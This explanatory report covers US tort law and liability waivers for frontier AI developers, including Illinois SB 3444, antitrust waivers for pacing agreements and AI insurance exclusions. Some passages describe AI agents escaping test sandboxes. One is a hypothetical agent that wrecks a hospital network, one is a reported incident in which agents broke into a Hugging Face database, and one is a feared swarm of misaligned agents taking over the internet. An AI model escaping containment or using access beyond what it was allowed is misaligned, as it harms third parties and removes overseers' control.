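# Liability limits for AI developers, the comparison with public services and utilities, and the case against a waiver

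## What does it mean to limit a company's liability?

Liability is the legal responsibility to pay for harm. Someone injured by a company's product or conduct can usually sue the company, which pays compensation if it loses. Legislatures sometimes change that rule for a particular industry. A liability waiver is a law or official decision that frees a party from paying for some or all of the harm it causes. Politicians and journalists also call it a shield, an exemption or an immunity.

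US politicians and companies are arguing over such waivers for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit liability for some harms from AI. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the AI labs were asking for "a liability exemption" and should not get one, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. There is still little regulation of how companies build these models. For now, the ordinary law of injuries largely governs them, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan observes, so a waiver's effect depends on what that law would otherwise make a developer pay.

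### Tort and negligence

Lawyers call this body of law tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan staff, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. Tort law exists to compensate that patient, to deter other surgeons and sometimes to punish. Judges made most of it, case by case, and nearly all of it is state law, so courts in Illinois and Texas can reach different answers on the same facts. It is also separate from criminal law. As CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a textbook for law students, explains, a dangerous driver may face a prosecution and a lawsuit over the same crash, brought by different parties seeking different things.

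The most general tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a driver looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist. The cyclist has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The driver owed her reasonable care, as every motorist does to other people on the road.
2. **Breach.** Looking at the phone fell short of that care.
3. **Damage.** She suffered a kind of harm that courts recognize, such as a broken arm or a wrecked bicycle. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for lost revenue alone.
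4. **Causation.** The crash would not have happened but for the phone, and the link between the two was direct enough that the driver could reasonably have anticipated this sort of injury.

If she wins, the driver owes her compensatory damages, meant to restore her to the position she was in before the harm. These can include money for pain. In exceptional cases, a court also adds punitive damages.

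### Defective products and dangerous activities

Someone hurt by a product can sometimes recover damages without showing that anybody was careless. Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products. Many judges take their definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, guidance that the American Law Institute published in 1998. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* sets out the three kinds of defect the Restatement recognizes. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was, as when one ladder in ten thousand leaves the factory with a cracked rung. A design defect affects every unit. Course notes from NYU Law (2014) reproduce the test for it, which is whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks. A heater that keeps running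 after it tips over might fail that test if a cheap cut-off switch would have prevented the fire. A product can also be defective because of its instructions or warnings, such as a drain cleaner that gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach and has no warning on the label.

Strict liability means liability without proof that the defendant was careless. Lawyers often describe all of product liability that way, but the description fits manufacturing defects much better than design defects. Under the 1998 Restatement, courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, a test that Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* places closer to negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the mix of strict liability and negligence also varies a good deal from state to state.

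A purer form of strict liability applies to activities that courts class as abnormally dangerous. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger injures a neighbor, its owner is liable even if the cage was well built. To decide whether an activity belongs in this class, judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to the list, and they typically do not apply this rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession.

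### An attack on a hospital network

In a hypothetical case, a criminal opens an account with a frontier developer, gets its model to write malicious software, and uses the software to disable the network of a large hospital group. The attack ruins $1.2 billion worth of servers, scanners and laboratory machines. The hospital group has never bought anything from the developer, so it is a third party, meaning someone who was harmed but had no contract with the company.

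Its clearest legal claim is against the criminal, who did the damage on purpose, but that claim is worth almost nothing. Even if the police find the criminal, he or she is very unlikely to have $1.2 billion, and a prison sentence would not replace the scanners. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof.

So the hospital group's lawyers turn to a claim against the developer, most likely for negligence. The group does not need a contract with the developer, because the general duty of care extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. To prove breach, the group has to show that a careful developer would have tested for this kind of misuse or installed safeguards against it. Proof that other developers routinely did so would be strong evidence.

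Causation is harder to establish. The developer will argue that the criminal could have managed without its model, and that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. Courts increasingly excuse a defendant on the second ground only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and many AI companies have acknowledged that serious misuse is possible. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider a very similar case, in which a bad actor uses a poorly safeguarded model to build a destructive computer worm, and they find it plausible that the developer is liable under existing law. They also expect states to disagree, as states already do about suits against gun makers after mass shootings.

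The hospital group could add a product claim, arguing that a model with better safeguards was a feasible alternative design. This claim would succeed only if the court accepted that the model is a product, which is unsettled. A claim that releasing the model was abnormally dangerous seems unlikely to succeed.

Patients harmed when the machines failed could also sue the developer, and they could sue the hospital group if it had carelessly left its systems exposed. A catering firm whose only loss was its hospital orders would probably recover nothing, because that loss is purely one of revenue. The developer could sue the criminal for breaking its terms of use, though that claim may be worth little.

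### How a law can cut these claims back

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) lists more than a dozen federal statutes that limit tort liability in quite different ways.

The strongest limit is an immunity, which stops the suit altogether. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars certain suits against gun makers and sellers over another person's unlawful use of a gun. Of the statutes in the catalogue, it is the closest to the hospital case. An immunity can be paired with another source of compensation. The PREP Act protects makers and distributors of certain medical products during a public health emergency, but it also created a fund for people who can't recover in court because of that protection.

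A liability cap lets a lawsuit go ahead but limits how much the defendant can be made to pay. For example, Congress restricted damages in some suits over the year 2000 computer date bug through the Y2K Act, and it limited the liability of airlines, aircraft manufacturers and airports in a statute passed after September 11, 2001.

A safe harbor protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, the Child Safety Lock Act of 2005 gives certain protections to gun owners who secure their weapons with a storage or safety device. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify AI developers who opt in, and that certified developers receive protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Without such a statute, obeying the regulations is only evidence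 of reasonable care, and a jury can still find the developer negligent.

A legislature can also raise the fault standard, so that a claimant must prove gross negligence (an extreme departure from reasonable care) or willful misconduct rather than ordinary carelessness. A driver who glances at a phone is negligent, while one who watches a film at seventy miles an hour is probably grossly negligent. Drafters often achieve the same result by granting an immunity with an exception for gross negligence, so a bill that headlines call an "immunity" may still allow those claims.

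In a government indemnity, the government promises to pay a company's liabilities, so taxpayers bear the cost and the injured person still collects. Congress went further in the swine flu program of 1976. People injured by the vaccine could not sue the manufacturers and had to claim against the United States, which could in some circumstances recover the money from a manufacturer.

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is harder to classify because its effect depends on the wording. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can displace state law completely or set a federal minimum that states may exceed. A federal act that displaced state negligence claims against AI developers and put nothing in their place would in effect be an immunity, but an act that displaced only state AI safety statutes could leave the hospital group's negligence claim intact.

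### Contracts and strangers

Companies can limit their liability by contract, without legislation. A gym, for example, has its members sign a form giving up claims for accidents. If a weight falls on a member's foot, the form may defeat the claim, but it does not affect the claim of a passer-by hit by a weight that goes out of the window, because the passer-by never agreed to it. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe contract as the law of deals and tort as the law of duties, and those duties do not depend on anyone's promise.

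American courts once held a manufacturer liable to people it had never dealt with only if its product was dangerous by nature, like poison or gunpowder. In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), a manufacturer had sold a flawed balance wheel for a circular saw, after pointing out the flaw to a buyer who wanted something cheap. The buyer lent the saw to a neighbor, and the wheel flew apart and killed him. The New York court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because a balance wheel was not dangerous by nature. Courts gave up that restriction in the twentieth century. Product liability now covers injury to buyers and third parties alike, according to the definition in Cohen's *Products Liability* (2003).

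A developer's terms of service can therefore limit what its customers recover, but not what the hospital group recovers. (If the group had subscribed to the model to manage patient records, the developer's lawyers would certainly argue that the terms covered this loss.) A company that wants to limit claims from people who aren't its customers has to ask lawmakers.

The table covers the hospital case, assuming the group has proved both its full loss and the developer's ordinary negligence. The $200 million cap is an arbitrary figure.

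| Form of limit | What the developer owes the hospital group | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 billion | The developer, as far as its money and insurance go |
| Immunity | Nothing | The hospital group and its insurers, unless the law creates a fund |
| Cap of $200 million | $200 million | The hospital group bears the other $1 billion |
| Safe harbor | Nothing if the developer met the conditions, otherwise $1.2 billion | Depends on the developer's compliance |
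| Raised fault standard | Nothing, unless the group can also prove gross negligence | The hospital group, in most cases |
| Government indemnity | $1.2 billion, which the government pays | Taxpayers |
| Preemption | Whatever the federal law leaves in place | Depends on the wording |
| Contract disclaimer | $1.2 billion | The developer, because the group signed nothing |

### Antitrust waivers

An antitrust waiver, by contrast, would let competitors cooperate in ways that competition law might forbid. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements among rivals to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development might count as one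 of these, because it is in form a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A safety defense might not help, since the Supreme Court rejected one from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. Labs that agree to slow down together risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss, while a lab that slows down on its own faces little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement.

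Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for this kind of waiver in an essay of September 12, 2026. He wanted competing labs to be free to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). In testimony days later, Bessent said the labs wanted to slow down together and were asking for "a waiver on liability". He then told CNBC that they wanted a "liability shield", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). Amodei's essay, however, had asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

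Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, understood that the labs were requesting an antitrust exemption and objected on competition grounds. In remarks carried by The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that companies seeking new regulation along with an antitrust exemption are asking for protection from challengers. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill gave Bessent some reason to suspect that the industry wanted a liability waiver, but Amodei's essay is poor evidence for it. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, writes of an exemption from "antitrust liability". The phrase is accurate, since breaking competition law also costs money, but it is easy to misread as a broader liability waiver.

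Suppose that, in the hospital case, the leading labs had obtained an antitrust waiver and agreed to hold back their new models for three months, and that the criminal struck after the release. The hospital group could sue as before. A liability waiver would defeat the group's suit, but it would not protect the labs from antitrust claims if they agreed to a pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists the allocation of liability among the risks that companies must manage beyond antitrust.

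An antitrust waiver could affect liability in one indirect way. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If rivals used a waiver to agree on a common standard, a developer that fell short of it would be easier to sue, and one that met it would have a better defense.

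## What limits have AI developers asked for?

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is the best-documented case of a frontier developer backing a liability waiver. State Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in Illinois on February 4, 2026. Under the main provision of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill thus combines a higher fault standard with a safe harbor. It creates no fund for the people who would lose their claims, and the number of people affected depends on the bill's definitions.

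### Which disasters SB 3444 would cover

The waiver is for developers of frontier models, defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or cost more than $100 million in computing power. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Wired report that the cost test would cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. A smaller company whose cheaper model did the same damage would get no protection. Neither would a business that bought access to a frontier model and used it carelessly, because the waiver covers only the company that trained the model.

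A "critical harm" must involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. It must also come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it. Under the text, even a weapons attack has to reach the casualty or damage threshold, although Tolomia lists the weapons as a separate kind of critical harm.

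The hospital attack described earlier, which ruined $1.2 billion of equipment, is large enough to qualify. It may still fall outside the definition because it involved substantial human intervention: a criminal requested the malicious software and then launched it. The developer's lawyers could reply that the definition extends to conduct that amounts to aiding and abetting a crime. Abetting requires someone else to commit the crime, so the drafters may have meant to include a model that assists a human criminal. A court could accept either argument.

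The waiver applies more clearly if an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, acts alone. Suppose the developer gives an agent a routine test, and the agent gets out onto the internet and wrecks the hospital group's machines. Pringle recounts a similar, small-scale incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of their system during a test and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

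Under SB 3444, if the agent destroys $0.9 billion of equipment, the loss is below the threshold and the hospital group can sue for all of it under ordinary negligence law. If the agent destroys $1.2 billion, the group recovers nothing unless it can prove recklessness, so the developer can owe more for the smaller loss. A $1 billion cap would have let the group recover up to $1 billion of the larger loss.

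Near the $1 billion threshold, the developer's experts would try to find extra damage and the hospital's experts would dispute it, the reverse of a normal lawsuit. The casualty threshold has the same effect, because 99 seriously injured patients could sue, but one more serious injury could defeat all of their claims. The definition also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer might try to reach $1 billion by adding up separate attacks.

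The table assumes that the developer was negligent and that it had published and followed the required documents.

| What happened | Property loss | Could the hospital group recover for negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal used the model to write the software, then launched the attack | $1.2 billion | Probably, but the developer could argue that the model aided and abetted a crime |
| An agent attacked on its own | $0.9 billion | Yes |
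| An agent attacked on its own | $1.2 billion | No |
| An agent attacked on its own, and 100 patients suffered serious injuries | $0.9 billion | No |
| An agent attacked on its own, after managers ignored tests that predicted it | $1.2 billion | Negligence would not be enough, but the group could try to prove recklessness |

### What a developer would have to do

Recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing about a serious risk. A developer that never checked whether its agents could escape a test has been careless, perhaps badly so, but could probably keep the waiver. If its staff had watched agents escape and managers had carried on regardless, the hospital group would have a case, but it would need the developer's internal records to prove it.

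Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that the bill sets the bar very low, because the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities. She is comparing the bill with strict liability for activities such as blasting, and courts have not put AI development in that class. The change from ordinary negligence is smaller but still large. The waiver would also defeat product claims, since the clause does not distinguish between kinds of civil claims.

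The required documents are not demanding. The safety protocol is a high-level summary of how the developer tests for critical harms, what level of risk would make it act, what safeguards it uses and how it secures its models against theft. The developer chooses the risk thresholds and can redact trade secrets. It has to disclose "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so it could satisfy the clause by stating that it will use none. It must have followed the protocol before releasing the model, but the clause contains no matching condition for the period after release, when customers are using and misusing the model. The transparency report, due on release, summarizes the test results and what the developer did about them.

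Developers can also qualify with less in several ways. A new model needs no documents of its own if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capability or risk from a model it evaluated earlier. A developer with a similar protocol can qualify by agreeing to be bound by certain European Union safety requirements, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. Compliance with another state's similar framework also counts. California and New York already require safety reports from frontier developers, so the waiver might have required almost nothing extra from the largest companies.

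Munis notes that the bill has no means of enforcing the safety plan. The bill doesn't even require anyone to publish one. A developer that publishes nothing goes without the waiver and faces the same law as before. Gabriel Weil called the arrangement "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from claims over extreme events in exchange for so little. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, so he is not neutral, but the text supports his description of the exchange.

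### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

OpenAI sent Caitlin Niedermeyer to testify for the bill. According to Tolomia, she argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework. A company spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said OpenAI supports approaches like this because they reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois have the technology. Niedermeyer's argument supports uniform rules, but uniform rules could still leave developers fully liable. Radice's argument comes closer to supporting the waiver if OpenAI thinks the threat of lawsuits would keep useful models off the market, but the reported statement doesn't include that claim.

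The whole Illinois act, including the waiver, would lapse under its final section once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Developers would then go back to ordinary tort law unless Congress had written a waiver of its own.

Anthropic opposed the bill in April, though another leading developer backed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill, which would have cut liability for the largest harms but still let people sue over smaller harms and reckless conduct. That spring, Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and would set up a system for reporting incidents. According to Munis, it would also make a developer liable if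 its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

SB 3444 did not advance, and the action log in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no committee vote. The Senate moved the bill's committee deadline from March 27 to April 24, then to May 15 and May 22. On May 22, the bill went back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started.

Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. The law, described in the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), requires large frontier developers to post a safety framework, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's briefing on the bill before the governor signed it, adds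 that developers must have an outside audit every year and that there is "no private right of action", meaning that only officials can sue over a breach of the statute. This differs from a waiver because a statute that creates no new right to sue does not cancel ordinary negligence claims. The hospital group could not sue a developer for skipping its audit, but it could still sue for negligence, and the skipped audit might help to prove its claim.

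### An earlier proposal in Congress

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a conditional federal immunity for AI developers. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would make developers immune from civil suits over their products' errors when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use the products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to have published technical documentation about the model, including its known limitations. A developer would lose the immunity for reckless or willful misconduct.

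Under the RISE Act, if a radiologist relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could still sue the radiologist for careless practice but could not sue the developer. The Act would not apply to the hospital attack, because nobody was giving professional advice to a client. Lummis and the Illinois drafters used much the same conditions, but in cases the RISE Act covers, the injured person can usually sue someone else who has insurance, while after an attack by a runaway agent there may be nobody else to sue.

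### The waiver in Amodei's essay

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under SB 3444, that would have been a critical harm, and the developer would have owed nothing unless someone proved recklessness. Amodei proposed that companies improve their models more slowly, without stopping training, so that safety work could keep up.

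Anthropic committed in the essay to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wanted governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. The "narrow waiver" relates to the agreement among companies. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

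He was vague about how far the waiver should go. He described it as a waiver for safety conversations, which might not protect an agreement to slow down. Koenig describes a larger request, in which AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about "a broad exemption from antitrust liability" so they could pursue a coordinated slowdown. Both versions concern only competition law.

An antitrust waiver might have blocked a lawsuit filed on September 18, depending on the waiver's wording. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which owns xAI's business. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements.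 The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

OpenAI did not join the request. Two days after the essay, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an antitrust exemption. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane saw no need for a waiver for those talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The talks seem to have been about safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown, so Lehane and Amodei may both have been right about the law.

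### Bessent's description and the record

Days after the essay, Bessent testified that the labs were asking for a liability exemption. He was partly right, in the literal sense that an antitrust exemption could protect a company from claims like *Buist*, and OpenAI had supported an actual liability waiver five months earlier.

But Bessent was talking about liability for harm. According to FedScoop, he argued that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold creators liable for what they build, and that Congress should not give the labs "a blank check on liability". No published request from September matches what he described. The Illinois bill had stalled in May. Only one of the leading labs is on record as backing it, and Anthropic had fought it.

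On CNBC a week later, Bessent described the request differently. He said the government could not absolve the labs and take on the responsibility itself, which would be an indemnity. He linked this to a 10% chance of extinction, a figure that Pringle traces to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger gave it as an estimate of risk, without asking for legal protection. Bessent may have heard other requests in private, since the administration had been holding safety discussions with the labs, but he cited none in the remarks that FedScoop and Pringle report.

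David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made a more careful version of the argument two days before Lehane spoke. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), a sympathetic piece in a conservative outlet, quotes his post at length. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and needed no one's permission. He correctly identified the waiver as an antitrust waiver and said it would let them "form a cartel". He also thought self-interest explained some of their caution, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

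Sacks complained that the companies wanted "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Regulatory approval does not ordinarily supersede product liability unless a statute provides for it, and Amodei's three steps do not include that protection. SB 3444 did include it, and a legislator could easily add a similar clause to a new approval regime, so Sacks had reason to watch for one. He had less reason to treat the companies' exposure to product liability as certain, because courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

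### Doubts about the antitrust waiver

Ferguson's objection was about competition, not compensation. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Indian Express reports that he presented his suspicion as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, shared that suspicion and objected to a few companies with common commercial interests writing the rules for AI while protected by a waiver.

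Other officials doubted that the labs needed an antitrust waiver. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

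That precedent covers only part of what Amodei wanted. Two labs that warn each other about a way to break their models' safeguards are doing roughly what the 2014 statement describes. The statement does not address decisions about output, such as an agreement between labs to hold back their next models until spring. As Mondaq points out, it does not necessarily resolve whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The officials' reassurance is therefore persuasive for safety talks but much less so for agreements on pacing.

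Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the easier part of what developers have asked for, a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that the proposal had gone into an annual defense bill. As described, the exemption would not cover joint limits on development or affect tort claims.

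### What the companies have supported since

In late September, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A voluntary accord between companies and the president cannot take away a third party's right to sue.

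Lehane said that OpenAI supports a framework for governing AI proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and is open to a Senate proposal on catastrophic risk from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Reuters reported that the Senate negotiations covered mandatory safeguards and a federal role in testing. Such a law might leave developers' liability unchanged, or its preemption clause might override state negligence claims as well as state safety statutes. OpenAI's testimony in Illinois is a reason to ask which of these it wants, and its support for a national framework does not answer that question.

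Anthropic has been more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined the federal law he would like, with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development. He wrote that AI regulation "should not be a substitute for, and should not weaken, existing tort liability", and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

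This is close to the opposite of SB 3444, which made compliance a condition of protection. Amodei is still defending existing law, not calling for more liability. He would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care and apportion responsibility by fault, which excludes the strict liability that applies to blasting and pet tigers. In the case of the runaway agent, the hospital group could sue for the full $1.2 billion but would have to show what the developer should have done differently.

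## What is the case for limiting developers' liability?

Developers and their allies argue that nobody knows yet what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and that a company should not be liable for failing to meet a standard that did not exist when it acted.

### An unsettled standard of care

A surgeon accused of carelessness can call other surgeons to describe normal practice. A frontier AI developer has less to point to, because the field has only a handful of developers and a few years of practice. Suppose a developer tested an agent for six weeks and saw no attempt to escape, but the agent escaped two months after release. A jury that had already seen the damage would have to decide whether six weeks was more than enough or far too short.

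There is some evidence that liability is unfair to new products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, by the economists Galasso and Luo (2024), reviews research on how people judge liability cases. After an injury, people tend to believe that someone should have foreseen the risk. In one experiment, judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

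But every new technology starts without a standard of care, and lawsuits help establish one. Companies that fear blame have a reason to agree on what careful release looks like, which The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, an opinion piece in favor of liability, describes as a good thing. Developers now also publish safety frameworks under state law, and a jury can compare their conduct with those frameworks. At most, the lack of a standard supports a safe harbor for developers who meet a demanding one. Immunity would remove much of the pressure to write that standard.

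### Responsibility for what customers do

The AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers for failing to take reasonable care. He compared AI models to electric motors. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Ng concluded that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. Meta added that many different companies help build an AI system, so responsibility should not automatically start with the one that trained the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

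The comparison is weak for most uses of AI. A manufacturer can't see how a motor is used after it leaves the factory, but a frontier developer usually runs its model on computers it controls. In the hospital attack, each of the criminal's requests therefore went through the developer's systems, and the developer could have refused them or closed the account. The Argument makes a similar point about consumer chatbots, which are finished products that reflect thousands of the developer's design decisions.

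Negligence law does not require a guarantee, so Ng's argument is much stronger against strict liability. It also has force when a developer publishes a model for download and someone retrains it to remove the safeguards, or when a harmful request looks innocent.

Developers already use contracts to pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A clinic that paid $30,000 for a year's access could recover no more than that for a failure that cost it millions. Several developers make an exception and cover their customers against intellectual property claims. Even large customers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell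 frontier models. A waiver would impose similar limits on people who never agreed to a contract.

### Ruinous verdicts

Insurers that specialize in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in RedState that one catastrophe could threaten the company responsible and potentially the whole industry. He suspects developers want government protection for this reason, though he admits there is little evidence of such a plan.

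The hospital attack would probably not ruin a leading developer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover. The settlement was larger than the hospital group's whole loss, yet the company was still able to prepare a stock market listing. The hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears from a swarm of agents could ruin a developer.

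Ordinary company law already limits investors' losses from such a disaster to the value of their shares. In a bankruptcy, new owners buy the model and the data centers, and the proceeds go to creditors, including the people who won the lawsuit. That process could be slow and disruptive for businesses that depend on the model. This is a reason to consider a high cap on liability, but a poor reason for a waiver, which would leave injured people with nothing from a company that could have paid them a great deal.

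### Insurers and AI exclusions

Companies normally insure against huge verdicts, but AI developers can't buy enough cover. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, a quarter of the hospital group's loss. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic incident.

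Insurers have understandable reasons for caution. The Geneva Association (2026), the industry's own think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found the worst problems with three of them:

- **Maximum loss.** A fault in one widely used model could injure thousands of policyholders at once. Insurance depends on most customers not having their fire on the same day.
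- **Average loss.** Past cases range from about 800 Canadian dollars, over bad advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, so an insurer has little basis for a premium.
- **Unequal information.** The customer knows how it uses AI and the insurer mostly doesn't.

In 2025, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* describes. Berkley's proposed wording covered any "actual or alleged" use of AI, so a business could lose its cover because a claimant merely alleged that it had used AI. Verisk, which writes standard forms used by much of the industry, then issued three optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising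 injury arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third applies to injury and damage from a business's products and completed work.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April of that year.

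Those numbers overstate the retreat, because filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG adopts the standard forms automatically and has said it has no current plans to apply this one. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were using them. He argued that without exclusions some insurers might decline to insure a customer at all. In October, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. A few companies sell dedicated cover, but in small amounts, and Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models stops at $50 million.

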